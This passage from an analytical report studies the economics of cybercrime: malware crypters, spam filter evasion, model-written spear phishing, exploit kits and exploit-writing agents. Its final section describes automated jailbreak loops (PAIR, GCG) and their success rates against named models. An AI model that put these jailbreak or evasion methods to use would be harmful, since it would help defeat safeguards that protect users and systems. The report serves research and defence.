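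There is little evidence on what these operations changed. Criminals had used AVCheck and the linked sites for more than a decade by 2025, so the Scan4You convictions evidently did not end private scanning. Three months after the Ukrainian arrest, Intel 471 saw no decline in the number of new crypters on offer. At least seven of the sellers in Recorded Future's survey began trading after the May 2025 seizure, and sellers had another private scanner to prove their claims. But the survey covers only sellers active within the past year, so it would include newcomers even without the seizure. Nobody appears to have compared prices, sales or detection rates before and after the seizure.

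Dutch police said the investigation had produced key evidence on the administrators and users of the seized sites AVCheck, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru. A private scanner keeps failed files away from antivirus vendors, but its operator may keep records of the customers who uploaded them. An attacker who seemed to risk no exposure at the time of the test can therefore be exposed years later, when police seize the server. That risk might deter some customers, but the market's survival suggests that it has not deterred enough of them to matter much.

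As of September 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre still described private scanning as a service that criminals often use alongside crypters. It also said that crypter services often operate from countries that tolerate them, and called for sustained international action.

### How long the disguise lasts

No independent measurement shows how long a freshly wrapped file stays undetected. Sellers guarantee anything from three days to a week, and a few claim several weeks or months. Intel 471 warns that sellers use the term "fully undetectable" freely, even when it is untrue. Dancho Danchev, writing for the antivirus company Webroot, examined a $20 service whose owner promised more than seven days, and could not see how the owner arrived at that number. Once customers spread their files, some will reach an antivirus vendor's monitoring network, and how soon depends on the customers.

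A guarantee is more useful for capping a customer's costs than for predicting how long his file will go undetected. If the seller re-wraps for free, the customer pays the same whether the file lasts six days or six hours, and the seller does the extra work. The customer still loses the victims he would have reached between detection and re-wrapping, which is presumably why the expensive plans promise to re-wrap files faster.

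Among these studies, only De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo published a before-and-after test. They took a June 2022 release of one of the most viewed crypters on HackForums, which antivirus vendors had already had time to analyse, and used it to wrap the Windows calculator and a program that mines cryptocurrency. They uploaded the original and wrapped versions to VirusTotal. No product flagged the original calculator, but 54 of 71 flagged the wrapped one. The original miner was detected by 22 of 68 products and the wrapped one by 36 of 66, and wrapping hid the miner from only three products.

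The products flagged the harmless calculator program after it had passed through the crypter, which shows that they were detecting the crypter itself. Using an old stub was therefore worse than using no disguise. This explains why customers pay repeatedly for current stubs, but the test covers only one crypter and two files, and it cannot show whether a current stub would have worked.

Sharing a stub shortens its life because a signature written for one customer's file can catch everybody else's. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer's campaign alone would lead a vendor to the stub once every ten days on average. A stub shared by five customers would then last about two days instead of ten, if their campaigns are independent. A careless customer who sends his file to millions of people would ruin it much sooner. If all five had private stubs, the seller would have to clean stubs just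 as often, but each detection would interrupt one customer instead of five, which partly explains why private plans cost more.

Private stubs may also be less distinct than the name suggests, because some HackForums sellers produced them with a common generator and varied only its settings. If antivirus vendors can recognise the generator, as they did with the Mutation Engine, they can detect all of its stubs. Free crypters are even more exposed. Intel 471 found more than 100 on the code-sharing site GitHub, where vendors can study them as easily as criminals can. Yet customers who fell out with the man arrested in Ukraine claimed that he used publicly available tools for his $100 service, and Intel 471 thinks he probably modified them to keep them working. If so, small changes to well-known code were enough to keep him in business for more than three years.

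### Watching what the program does

The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that re-wrapping malware makes each shared detection less useful. A single service can produce hundreds of distinct files from one piece of malware, and the attacker may already have replaced a wrapped file by the time one defender has found it and told the others. The centre therefore advises analysts to focus on behaviour and to scan memory while programs run, because wrapped malware, like a polymorphic virus, has to decrypt itself in memory.

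Recorded Future gives similar advice. A seller can change a file's appearance in minutes, but the stub still has to unpack the malware, place it in memory and start it, and those steps are harder to remove. Sellers have responded by making these steps harder to observe. Many stubs check whether they are running in a simulated computer, wait before doing anything suspicious, or try to switch off the antivirus software. The Australian advisory suggests treating some of these evasions as warning signs themselves. That will catch some crypters but could also raise false alarms, as rules against packers did.

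Neither Recorded Future nor the Australian Cyber Security Centre reports how often behavioural detection catches wrapped malware, so their advice rests on expert judgement. The advisory also recommends application control, which lets a computer run only programs its administrator has approved. A new disguise does not help an unapproved program run, but somebody has to maintain the list of approved programs.

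## Spam templates and individually written phishing

Like malware writers, spammers had a problem with identical copies. Mail providers pooled fingerprints of bulk messages, so once a few providers had seen a message, the others could block it too. According to *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010), spammers began using templates around 2004 to get round these shared databases. A template produces a slightly different message for each recipient, much as a polymorphic engine produces a different file for each victim. Unlike malware, which can look like gibberish until it runs, a spam message has to make sense to the person who opens it.

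### Form letters with random parts

Most spam in this period came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control. The operator sent every machine a template to fill in and mail out. Some of the text was fixed, and the machine filled in the rest with random characters or with phrases from lists, such as subject lines, senders' names or links. One template that the Storm botnet used in February 2008 took its subject line and its only sentence from a list of headlines about the FBI and Facebook, and its link from a list of domains. If each list had 50 entries (an invented number), the template could produce 125,000 different messages even without random characters.

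Templates were easy to write, and each one lasted a long time. One pharmacy campaign in 2008 sent almost 350 million messages from nine templates, or about 39 million per template, so the writing took almost no effort per message.

### Hiding spam among innocent words

Varying the wording defeats a fingerprint but not a filter that judges the words themselves. The most popular filter of this kind, called naive Bayes, uses mail that people have already labelled to estimate how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. It then gives each new message a score:

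score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over the words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. A word raises a message's score if it is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and lowers it if it is less common. The filter blocks any message whose score passes a threshold. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words that are more common in legitimate mail until the message gets through.

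Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words this takes. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word scores, but the maximum entropy filter sets the scores in a way that separates spam from legitimate mail more accurately. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

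| How the spammer picks words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | none | no number works | no number works |
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | none | 112 | 149 |
| By testing, keeping the first that help | about 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| By testing, keeping the best | about 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

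Random words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. A spammer also could not count on getting figures as good as 112 and 149. They come from different collections of English text, and the collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, so he would not know which to use without testing.

A spammer with an account behind the filter can test messages by mailing them to himself and seeing which arrive. Lowd and Meek think it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to find a word list that then gets 10 million messages through. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

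Spammers can reuse the word list, so its value depends on how long it keeps working. At first, the lists found by testing cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63 to almost 100 percent. After retraining on 5,000 more messages, including spam altered in this way, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the retrained filters were tested only against the old lists. Whether retraining works in the long run depends on how quickly spammers can find new lists, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that retraining would be faster.

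### Working out the template from the spam

Someone who has a botnet's spam template can write a filter that matches every message the template can produce. Extracting the template from a botnet's control traffic took a lot of manual work, so Pitsillidis and colleagues worked from the messages instead. They ran captured bots in a sealed environment, intercepted the spam the bots tried to send, and used a program called Judo to reconstruct the template from it.

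Judo first finds the stretches of text that occur in every message and treats them as fixed. It then classifies each gap between them as either a phrase from a list or random characters. Using a list makes the filter more exact, but the filter misses spam containing any listed phrase that was not in Judo's sample. Suppose the rarest phrase seen so far appears in a share f of m messages. If the list had one more phrase that was about as common, the chance that it would appear in none of the m messages is at most (1 − f/(1 + f))^m. With four messages and a rarest phrase that appears once, f is 0.25 and this limit is 0.8^4, or 41 percent. Judo accepts a list as complete only when the limit is below 1 percent, which would take 21 messages at the same f.

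When trained on 1,000 messages, Judo's filters caught every message from Storm templates that contained links. Stock tips without links were harder to filter because they were short and consisted almost entirely of list entries, but for 99 percent of those templates the filters missed at most 0.22 percent of messages.

A more realistic test used live spam from four botnets. Judo learned from one bot in each botnet and filtered the spam from that botnet's other bots. It missed less than 1 percent in most runs and 3.56 percent in the worst, including every message that arrived before a filter was ready. The filters matched none of about a million legitimate messages. In an earlier test, filters for one botnet, Rustock, had matched a few, on average no more than one in 10,000. A commercial spam filter at the researchers' university caught only 7.5 percent of the spam from Gheg, one of the four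 botnets, because those messages were in German and routed their links through google.com.

Judo reduces N, the number of successes a generator yields. A template that could have served for 39 million messages stops working within minutes, and even a large botnet would earn little in that time. If 10,000 machines (an invented number) each sent 150 messages a minute, roughly the rate of the bots in the test, they would send 1.5 million messages a minute. The spam campaign in Herley's example earned $0.000008 per message, and at that rate the botnet would bring in $12 a minute. To keep earning it, the spammer would have to keep writing new templates.

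Pitsillidis and colleagues expected spammers to adapt. The easiest response would be to give every bot a different template, so that a filter learned from one bot would miss spam from the rest. More elaborate scrambling would also hinder Judo, but it would make messages harder to read and so lose customers. A language model could reduce that problem, because it can reword a whole message and keep it readable. The message would still need a link, though, and blacklists picked up the new domains in Storm's templates after an average of 18 minutes.

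### What spammers still had to pay for

Spending less on wording could do little to raise spammers' profits, because most of their costs and losses came from other parts of the business. Several of the researchers behind Judo had measured this in 2008 by running machines inside the Storm botnet and changing the links in its spam to point to their own copy of the pharmacy site. Of almost 350 million messages, an estimated 83 million reached a mail server that accepted them. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy something, worth a total of $2,731.88, none of which went through because the copy showed an error at the checkout. Herley's example uses the same campaign.

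Sending spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages, so a spammer who hired a botnet for this campaign would have paid more than $25,000 to earn less than $3,000. If better writing had doubled the response, the spammer would have earned about $2,700 more and still lost about $20,000. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so avoided paying that price.

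The spammer would have had other expenses too. *The Underground Economy of Spam* describes forums where spammers could buy address lists, software for managing campaigns, and help with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

Collecting the money was harder still. Researchers ordered pills, fake watches and software from shops advertised in spam. They obtained transaction details for 76 purchases and reported in 2011 that only 13 banks had processed them. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam the researchers had collected. A spammer could replace a blocked domain for less than a dollar and choose among thousands of hosting companies, but a new merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, took days or weeks to arrange. When the researchers kept ordering for another four months, many shops changed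 banks, but only one bank was not among the original 13. The researchers proposed that US card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. They did not test the proposal, but a shop that cannot take payment gains nothing from spam that gets past a filter.

### Phishing written for one person

Phishing can earn far more per reply than pharmacy spam, so attackers can justify putting more work into each message. Until recently, a person had to research each victim. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do this work instead. Their tool gathered information about each target, built a profile of the person's likely weak points, and wrote and sent an email tailored to that profile.

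The trial divided 101 people into four groups. Of those who received arbitrary phishing emails, 12 percent clicked the link. The rate was 54 percent for personal emails written by human experts, 54 percent for those the tool wrote without help, and 56 percent for those a person produced with the tool. The 54 percent rate is 4.5 times the rate for arbitrary emails, the same ratio as in the older experiment that Herley cites.

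The gap between personal and arbitrary emails is too large to be explained by chance. The finding that models matched people is less certain. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 members, and a trial that small could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The trial also counted clicks, and a person who clicks may still notice something wrong before typing in a password. Even so, models that are now almost two years old did well enough to suggest that an attacker can mass-produce bespoke emails without a skilled writer for every target.

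Ethical concerns limit how directly researchers can test this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which covers emails that models tailor using people's public social media posts, has participants rate messages instead of sending them to the people they target. One group saw three model-written emails, and the other saw three real phishing emails from an industry archive. Each group also saw two harmless emails. This comparison can show whether model-written phishing arouses less suspicion than real phishing, but not how often a busy employee would fall for it or what an attacker would earn.

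Models can also help to detect phishing. When Heiding and colleagues asked language models to judge the intention behind emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well above 90 percent with few false alarms, and it caught several phishing emails that had seemed harmless to people. But an attacker pays only for the emails he writes, while a mail provider has to screen everybody's mail. Suppose, for illustration, that reading or writing an email with a model costs a tenth of a cent and that one email in 1,000 is phishing. The provider then spends a dollar for every phishing email, a thousand times what the attacker spent. Running cheaper filters first would narrow the gap, provided they pass on to the model the emails that need a closer look.

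### Tailoring attacks to many small targets

Carlini and colleagues argue that the same change will reach well beyond phishing emails. Ransomware, for example, encrypts every victim's files and demands payment, but many victims have backups, and some would pay far more to keep a secret. If a model can read what is on each machine, an attacker can look for whatever that victim would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that malware could choose which of a victim's contacts to approach and imitate the victim's writing style, instead of sending itself to the whole address book.

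The researchers also searched for passwords in translated versions of Enron's email. In one test, the conventional scanning tool found only 21 passwords when the documents were in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The language model's results varied by no more than about 6 percent between languages. An attacker using older tools would have had to adapt them for each language, but a language model removes much of that work.

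Some of the other searches cost more than they were likely to earn. In one, a model searched a million random images from the web and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information. At about a cent per image, each find cost more than $800. Carlini and colleagues accept that this isn't profitable yet, but expect it to be as prices fall. They point out that GPT-4o mini found passwords better than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price.

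They also argue that mistakes matter little to criminals, because an attacker whose model spoils 10 percent of attacks loses 10 percent of the proceeds. That is true only if a failed attack has no other consequences for the attacker. An employee who reports a badly judged email gives defenders the sender's address and the link, which they can use to block the campaign's other emails, however differently the model worded them. The attacker could then lose much more than 10 percent of the proceeds.

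Better phishing emails may be worth little to a bank thief who is limited by something else, such as a shortage of money mules. Suppose he has enough mules for only ten transfers a week, however many passwords he steals, and needs 10,000 generic emails to get ten usable passwords. Tailored emails that work 4.5 times as well would cut that to about 2,200, saving him 62 cents on delivery at $80 per million messages. If each tailored email costs a tenth of a cent to write (again an invented price), he spends $2.22 on the writing and ends up $1.60 worse off. He would make that back if tailoring added just 16 cents to the average transfer, for instance by leading him to richer accounts.

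Blackmail would avoid the shortage of mules, because the victim sends the money himself. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the Enron mail employee by employee and correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Processing all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars at early 2025 prices, or a few tens of dollars per mailbox. Cheaper models would reduce that cost, but the attacker would still have to break into each mailbox, make a threat the victim believes, and collect the money without getting caught, none of which the experiment tested.

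## Exploit kits and the automatic writing of exploits

Anyone who wants to read a victim's mail or lock their files first has to get into the victim's machine. From 2006, criminals could buy an exploit kit to do this. An exploit kit is a packaged set of exploits that it tries against each visitor's browser to install the buyer's malware. Visiting a web page with out-of-date software was enough to infect the victim, without opening an attachment or typing in a password, so researchers call this a drive-by download.

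### Who does what in a drive-by infection

A drive-by infection often starts on a legitimate website that attackers have hacked. Hidden code on the page sends the visitor's browser through a chain of other addresses to the server where the kit runs. *EKHUNTER* (Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues, 2015) describes the most common routine among the 30 kits it studied. The kit identifies the visitor's browser, plugins, operating system and location, and checks whether one of its exploits fits. If the exploit works, the machine downloads and runs the customer's malware, and the kit records the new victim in its statistics. If the exploit fails, the visitor sees a harmless page.

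Three parties can share this work. One brings the visitors, another writes and maintains the kit, and the third owns the malware and makes money from the infected machines. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes a traffic buyer that paid website owners $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits, regardless of quality, and sent the visitors to servers running Blackhole, the leading kit of the time. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9 to 14 percent of the machines it tried. At a 10 percent infection rate and the $1.60 per thousand that another buyer paid for Russian visitors, the traffic for one infection cost 1.6 cents. Some traffic buyers sold completed malware installations, so their customers needed neither a website nor a kit.

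### How much malware came through kits

To see how far the malware trade relied on such services, Grier and colleagues collected more than 10,000 distinct malware files from drive-by downloads in the spring of 2012. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, supplied about half the files, along with the 77,353 web addresses that had led to them. The rest came from servers running Blackhole and a rival kit, Phoenix. Attackers repacked the same malware so often that comparing the files themselves helped little, so the researchers ran them in a sealed environment and grouped them by behaviour. Analysts then identified the larger groups.

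Drive-by downloads installed 32 malware families, while a collection of malicious email attachments contained six. Of the 17 families whose servers drew the most visits, 11 spread through at least one kit, including nine that spread through Blackhole. About 47 percent of the domains where infections began were linked to kits, including 28 percent linked to Blackhole. The true share for kits may be higher, because another 49 percent of the domains led straight to a malware file, with no sign of whether a kit was involved. The paper's summary attributes 92 percent of the malicious addresses to nine kits, but that figure appears to include these unattributed files.

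The families made money in different ways, including stealing bank passwords, selling fake antivirus software and hijacking web searches. ZeroAccess, which accounted for 35 percent of visits, was a tool for installing other malware, so its owners could resell the machines they infected. Someone who could turn stolen passwords into cash no longer had to understand browsers, and a kit author could earn a living without recruiting money mules.

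Defenders put a lot of pressure on the kits' servers. The median domain hosting an exploit was active for only 2.5 hours, while the hacked websites that supplied the visitors were around for a median of 44 of the 60 days the data covered. The attackers pointed the hacked sites at a new domain. Google had listed only 22 percent of the exploit domains, mostly longer-lived ones, and the median listed domain had already been receiving visitors for 17 hours when it was listed.

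### What Blackhole cost

A year's licence for Blackhole cost about $1,500. Softpedia lists both the three-month and six-month licences at $700, so one of those figures is probably wrong. Customers could also rent a server with the kit already installed, with hosting, domain names and new exploits included. Grier and colleagues report rents from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and could not explain why the range was so narrow. Other kits became more expensive as the market grew. A Phoenix licence cost $400 in November 2009 and at least $2,200 about two years later.

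A customer who rented Blackhole for a month and bought a million visits at $1.60 per thousand would pay $2,100. At a 10 percent success rate, he would infect 100,000 machines for about two cents each, of which half a cent would go to the kit. He would also have to pay for a crypter, and the success rate may well be below 10 percent with cheap traffic.

The kit is cheap because its author spreads the price of each exploit, F in the earlier formulas, over all his customers. If an exploit cost $10,000 to write and 100 customers each used it to infect 100,000 machines (invented figures), it would add a tenth of a cent to the cost of each infection. As with the Mutation Engine, sharing the software also made the attacks easier to recognise. Every Blackhole customer's domain used the same format for web addresses, which Grier and colleagues could use to recognise the kit. Eshete and colleagues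 also found more than 180 security flaws in 16 of the 30 kits they studied, and automatically generated working attacks on six of the kits.

Exploit kits are sold with reusable exploits, which they choose and deliver automatically, but somebody still has to find each vulnerability and write an exploit for it. An early version of Blackhole relied on flaws from 2009 and 2010, according to Softpedia. Some later kits added exploits much faster, occasionally before the software's maker had issued a patch.

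### Why attackers kept using old exploits

Old flaws were good enough because so many people had not installed the patches. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turn this into a theory of when a mass attacker will pay for a new exploit. Suppose M machines are potential targets and an exploit works on a share θ of them. If owners patch at a steady rate λ, the number of machines still vulnerable after time t is M × θ × e^(−λt). The attacker's income therefore shrinks gradually, while a new exploit costs F immediately. The best time to replace the old exploit is

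T* = (1/δ) × log [F/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × s × M]

Here r is the revenue from one infected machine, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and s is the share of machines that only the new exploit can infect. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive and less if it can infect many additional machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program infects no additional machines, so he has little reason to pay for one. If F is close to zero, he can add exploits without waiting.

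Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. They looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether both used the same vulnerability. A different vulnerability became the more likely choice only after roughly 800 days, and about 20 percent of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same one. An earlier version of the work, Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), similarly found that attackers replaced an exploit after about two years.

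As predicted, attackers rarely used two exploits against the same version of a program. The main exception was Internet Explorer 7, where the code for one exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for another, so adding the second took almost no extra work.

The data cover attacks that Symantec's products recognised, not successful infections, and the fullest version of the main model explains only about 13 percent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also consider another explanation, that few people can write exploits and those people have limited time, but they think the busy underground market makes this unlikely. Under either explanation, skilled work limited the supply of new exploits.

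In a drive-by attack, the server's domain thus lasted for hours and the disguise on the malware perhaps for days, but the exploit could last for two years. Attackers could keep using an exploit that was expensive to write because they could replace the domains and disguises cheaply and automatically. The model also depends on this cheap replacement, since it assumes that keeping an old exploit in service costs almost nothing compared with writing a new one.

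### Why exploit kits declined

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, who called himself Paunch, in October 2013. Without his updates, the kit soon fell out of use. Grier and colleagues had warned that many other kits could replace any that disappeared, and another kit, Angler, became the market leader.

Angler disappeared too, in mid-2016. As it faded, its rival Neutrino doubled its rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month, according to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016). The new rent was 14 times what Grier and colleagues had reported for Blackhole. Neutrino could double its price only if customers still wanted kits, so the loss of Angler seems to have reduced supply rather than demand. The trade never recovered as it had after Paunch's arrest, even though high prices would normally attract new sellers.

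The most likely reason is that kits were running out of things to exploit. They had depended heavily on browser plugins, especially Java and Flash. Trend Micro lists four vulnerabilities that kits adopted in the first half of 2016, three in Flash and one in Silverlight, a similar plugin from Microsoft. Browser makers were already removing these plugins. Chrome stopped supporting the Java plugin in 2015 and Firefox in 2017, and Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. Kits then needed exploits for the browser itself, which were harder to write, and browsers increasingly updated themselves automatically. In the work-averse model, removing a plugin cuts θ and automatic updates raise λ. Both changes leave fewer machines from which to recover the cost of a new exploit.

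Arrests explain the sudden drops better than the technical changes do. More than a billion systems still had Flash in 2016, so its slow retirement cannot explain why Angler disappeared within a few weeks. But arrests alone do not explain why the market recovered once and not a second time. The decline of plugins and the spread of automatic updates explain that, although this is an inference from the order of events. Police action may also have deterred people from starting new kits.

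### Language models that write exploits

Exploit kits cut the cost of every part of an attack except the exploit itself, which language models are beginning to write. Researchers usually test these models on published vulnerabilities, most of which are listed in a public catalogue called CVE. By March 2026 the catalogue held more than 337,000 entries and was growing by about 248 a day, according to *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026).

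Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-GENIE from several agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software tools. One group of agents collects what is known about a vulnerability, a second rebuilds the vulnerable software, a third writes an exploit, and a fourth writes a program to check that the exploit works. Other agents review the work, partly because the models sometimes attacked a mock-up of the software instead of the real thing. The system reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51 percent), with no human help on individual cases, at an average cost of $2.77 each. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40.

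For comparison, Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities by hand, almost ten hours each. If we assume a wage of $50 an hour, that is about $490 per vulnerability. The two sets of vulnerabilities differ, though, and CVE-GENIE's task was often easier because many public advisories already include a demonstration of the flaw, which the agents only had to get running. An exploit also counted as a success if it triggered the flaw, even if it would have been useless to an attacker.

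Costs and success rates vary widely with the target. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports costs of 5 to 8 cents per valid exploit for simple kinds of flaw in small JavaScript packages. But on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, the best success rate was 13 percent, according to *FORGE* (2026). In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), three leading agents tested on 80 vulnerabilities did well on simple libraries but consistently failed on services that had several connected parts and required a login. Newer models may do better.

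### From a crash to a working attack

Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, describe exploitation as a ladder that starts with reaching the faulty code and ends with running the attacker's own code on the machine. Many tests stop before the last step. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), for example, agents working without human help reproduced 56 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 56 percent of those they tried, but Lee and Brumley point out that these successes were crashes. The average cost was $4 per attempt, or about $7 per success.

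*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. In the main comparison, which ran with standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the vulnerabilities, or 17 percent. The paper reports costs for six other models but not for Mythos Preview. Dividing a model's average cost per attempt by its success rate, the earlier term g/p, gives the cost of one working exploit.

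| Model | Successes out of 898 | Average cost of a successful attempt | Average cost of all attempts | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

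GLM-5.1's successful attempts cost the least, but its exploits were the most expensive once failed attempts were counted, because nearly all of its attempts failed. The figures for the weaker models are based on a handful of successes and could easily have come out differently. An attacker who could tell in advance which flaws were easy to exploit would pay less than the table suggests. Success rates fell substantially, though not to zero, with the standard defences switched on.

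Lee and Brumley tested agents on 41 vulnerabilities in V8 with every defence left on, giving them the patch and a short description of each flaw. Eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often cause a crash, but only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one vulnerability and only when it used its maker's software tools. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran its own code on 18. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. The bounty suggests how much this skill was worth before a model could supply it, though it does not measure labour costs.

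Understanding a published flaw and triggering it in simple software is therefore the part of F that has fallen most. Going on to take control of a well-defended browser has become cheap, if at all, only for people with access to the best models. These tests supplied the vulnerability, so they don't measure the cost of finding a new one.

### What testing and patching still cost

An exploit written by an agent can be reused on every machine that still has the flaw, whereas each variant from a polymorphic engine may work only once. The agent needs a constant supply of new flaws. It also needs the source code, which many companies do not publish, so it could not try every new flaw. Even if it could, trying all 248 of a day's new vulnerability entries would cost less than $700 at CVE-GENIE's average.

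The attacker also needs somewhere to test. ExploitGym's agents could attack a practice target repeatedly and reset it after a failure, so they could check whether an exploit worked without risking detection. An attacker can build a similar target for software he can download, but this can be a large part of the work. According to *FORGE*, 110 of CVE-GENIE's 413 failures occurred because it could not set up the vulnerable software, and another 198 because it ran out of time or money. If the target is a company's private service, the attacker may have to test on the real system, where each failed attempt can alert the defenders.

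Patching limits the value of an exploit however little it costs to write. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which it could take more than six months for 90 percent of vulnerable systems to receive a patch. If the same share of the remaining systems were patched each day, half would still be vulnerable after about 54 days, so an exploit that took a week to write would lose few victims. If automatic updates reached 90 percent of machines within a week (an invented figure), half would be safe after about two days and only 1 percent would remain vulnerable after two weeks. A person who took two weeks to write the exploit would find almost every machine patched, while an agent that took two hours could still reach most of them, so the agent's speed may matter more than its price when software updates itself.

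Cheaper exploits should also change which programs attackers choose. An exploit for a program they have ignored makes all its users potential victims, while a second exploit for a program they can already break adds little. At $259 per exploit, even a program with 10,000 users might be worth attacking if the attacker has a cheap way to reach them. This supports Carlini and colleagues' argument that obscure software will lose the protection of not being worth the effort.

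These costs don't include getting past a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the safeguards disabled, under programmes for trusted researchers. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports that refusals reduce the number of exploits that models attempt. A criminal who wants to use one of the best hosted models therefore has to get past its safeguards first, possibly with a jailbreak.

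## How attacker language models generate and refine jailbreaks

People wrote the early jailbreaks by trial and error, rewording a request after each refusal until the chatbot complied. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* that this takes creativity and a lot of time, and they used a second language model to do it instead.

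Most automated attacks now use much the same loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, and the target model answers it. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answer by how far it complies with the harmful request. The attacker model then uses its earlier prompt, the answer and the score to write a new prompt. The loop ends when the judge scores an answer as a success or the attacker's budget runs out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide the loop into four steps (propose, score, select and update) and point out that human attackers follow them too.

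In the earlier formulas, G is the cost of setting up the loop and g is the cost of one pass through it. Unlike a private antivirus scanner, the judge can only score answers that the target has already given, so the developer of a hosted target model can see every candidate.

### Recombining, refining and searching

Software can take over different parts of a jailbreak writer's work. The simplest part to automate is recombining known techniques, such as role-play, fictional settings or a change of language. Like a polymorphic engine, this varies the appearance of attacks that defenders have already seen. Training a model to resist the underlying techniques may therefore stop many variants at once.

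Refining means improving one prompt for one request, using the target's answers as a guide. It replaces bespoke work by automating the trial and error that a person would otherwise repeat for each request.

A universal search looks for a single text that works on many requests. The search may be expensive, but it yields a reusable attack.

Human-written templates show how a reusable attack can become less effective. Chao and colleagues took ten of the most successful templates, each usable with any request, from a public website. On average, the templates worked on 56 percent of requests to Vicuna, a lightly protected open model, but on only 3 percent of requests to GPT-4 and none to Llama-2 or two Claude models. The developers of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Claude could also read the website, which may explain the difference.

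Much of the refining consists of recombining known tricks. When Nasr and colleagues examined the prompts their automated search had found, they noticed no strategy that was new to the research literature or the internet. The search had used the target model's answers to choose among existing tricks and adapt them.

### GCG, PAIR and TAP

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a short string to a request and changes the string a little at a time. It uses the target's internal calculations to choose changes that make a harmful answer more likely, so it works directly only on models whose internals the attacker can inspect. GCG can search for a string that works on many requests, but Chao and colleagues ran it on one request at a time for their comparison. It took about 256,000 queries per request and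 succeeded on 56 percent of requests to Vicuna and 2 percent of requests to Llama-2.

Chao and colleagues' own method, PAIR, only requires sending prompts to the target and reading its answers. For each request, the attacker, the open model Mixtral, ran 30 conversations of up to three attempts each, so no request took more than 90 queries. They tried 100 harmful requests on seven targets and reported the average number of queries for the requests that succeeded. The last column of the table adds the queries spent on failed requests, assuming each used all 90.

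| Target | Requests jailbroken, out of 100 | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4 | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | none | no success in 9,000 queries |

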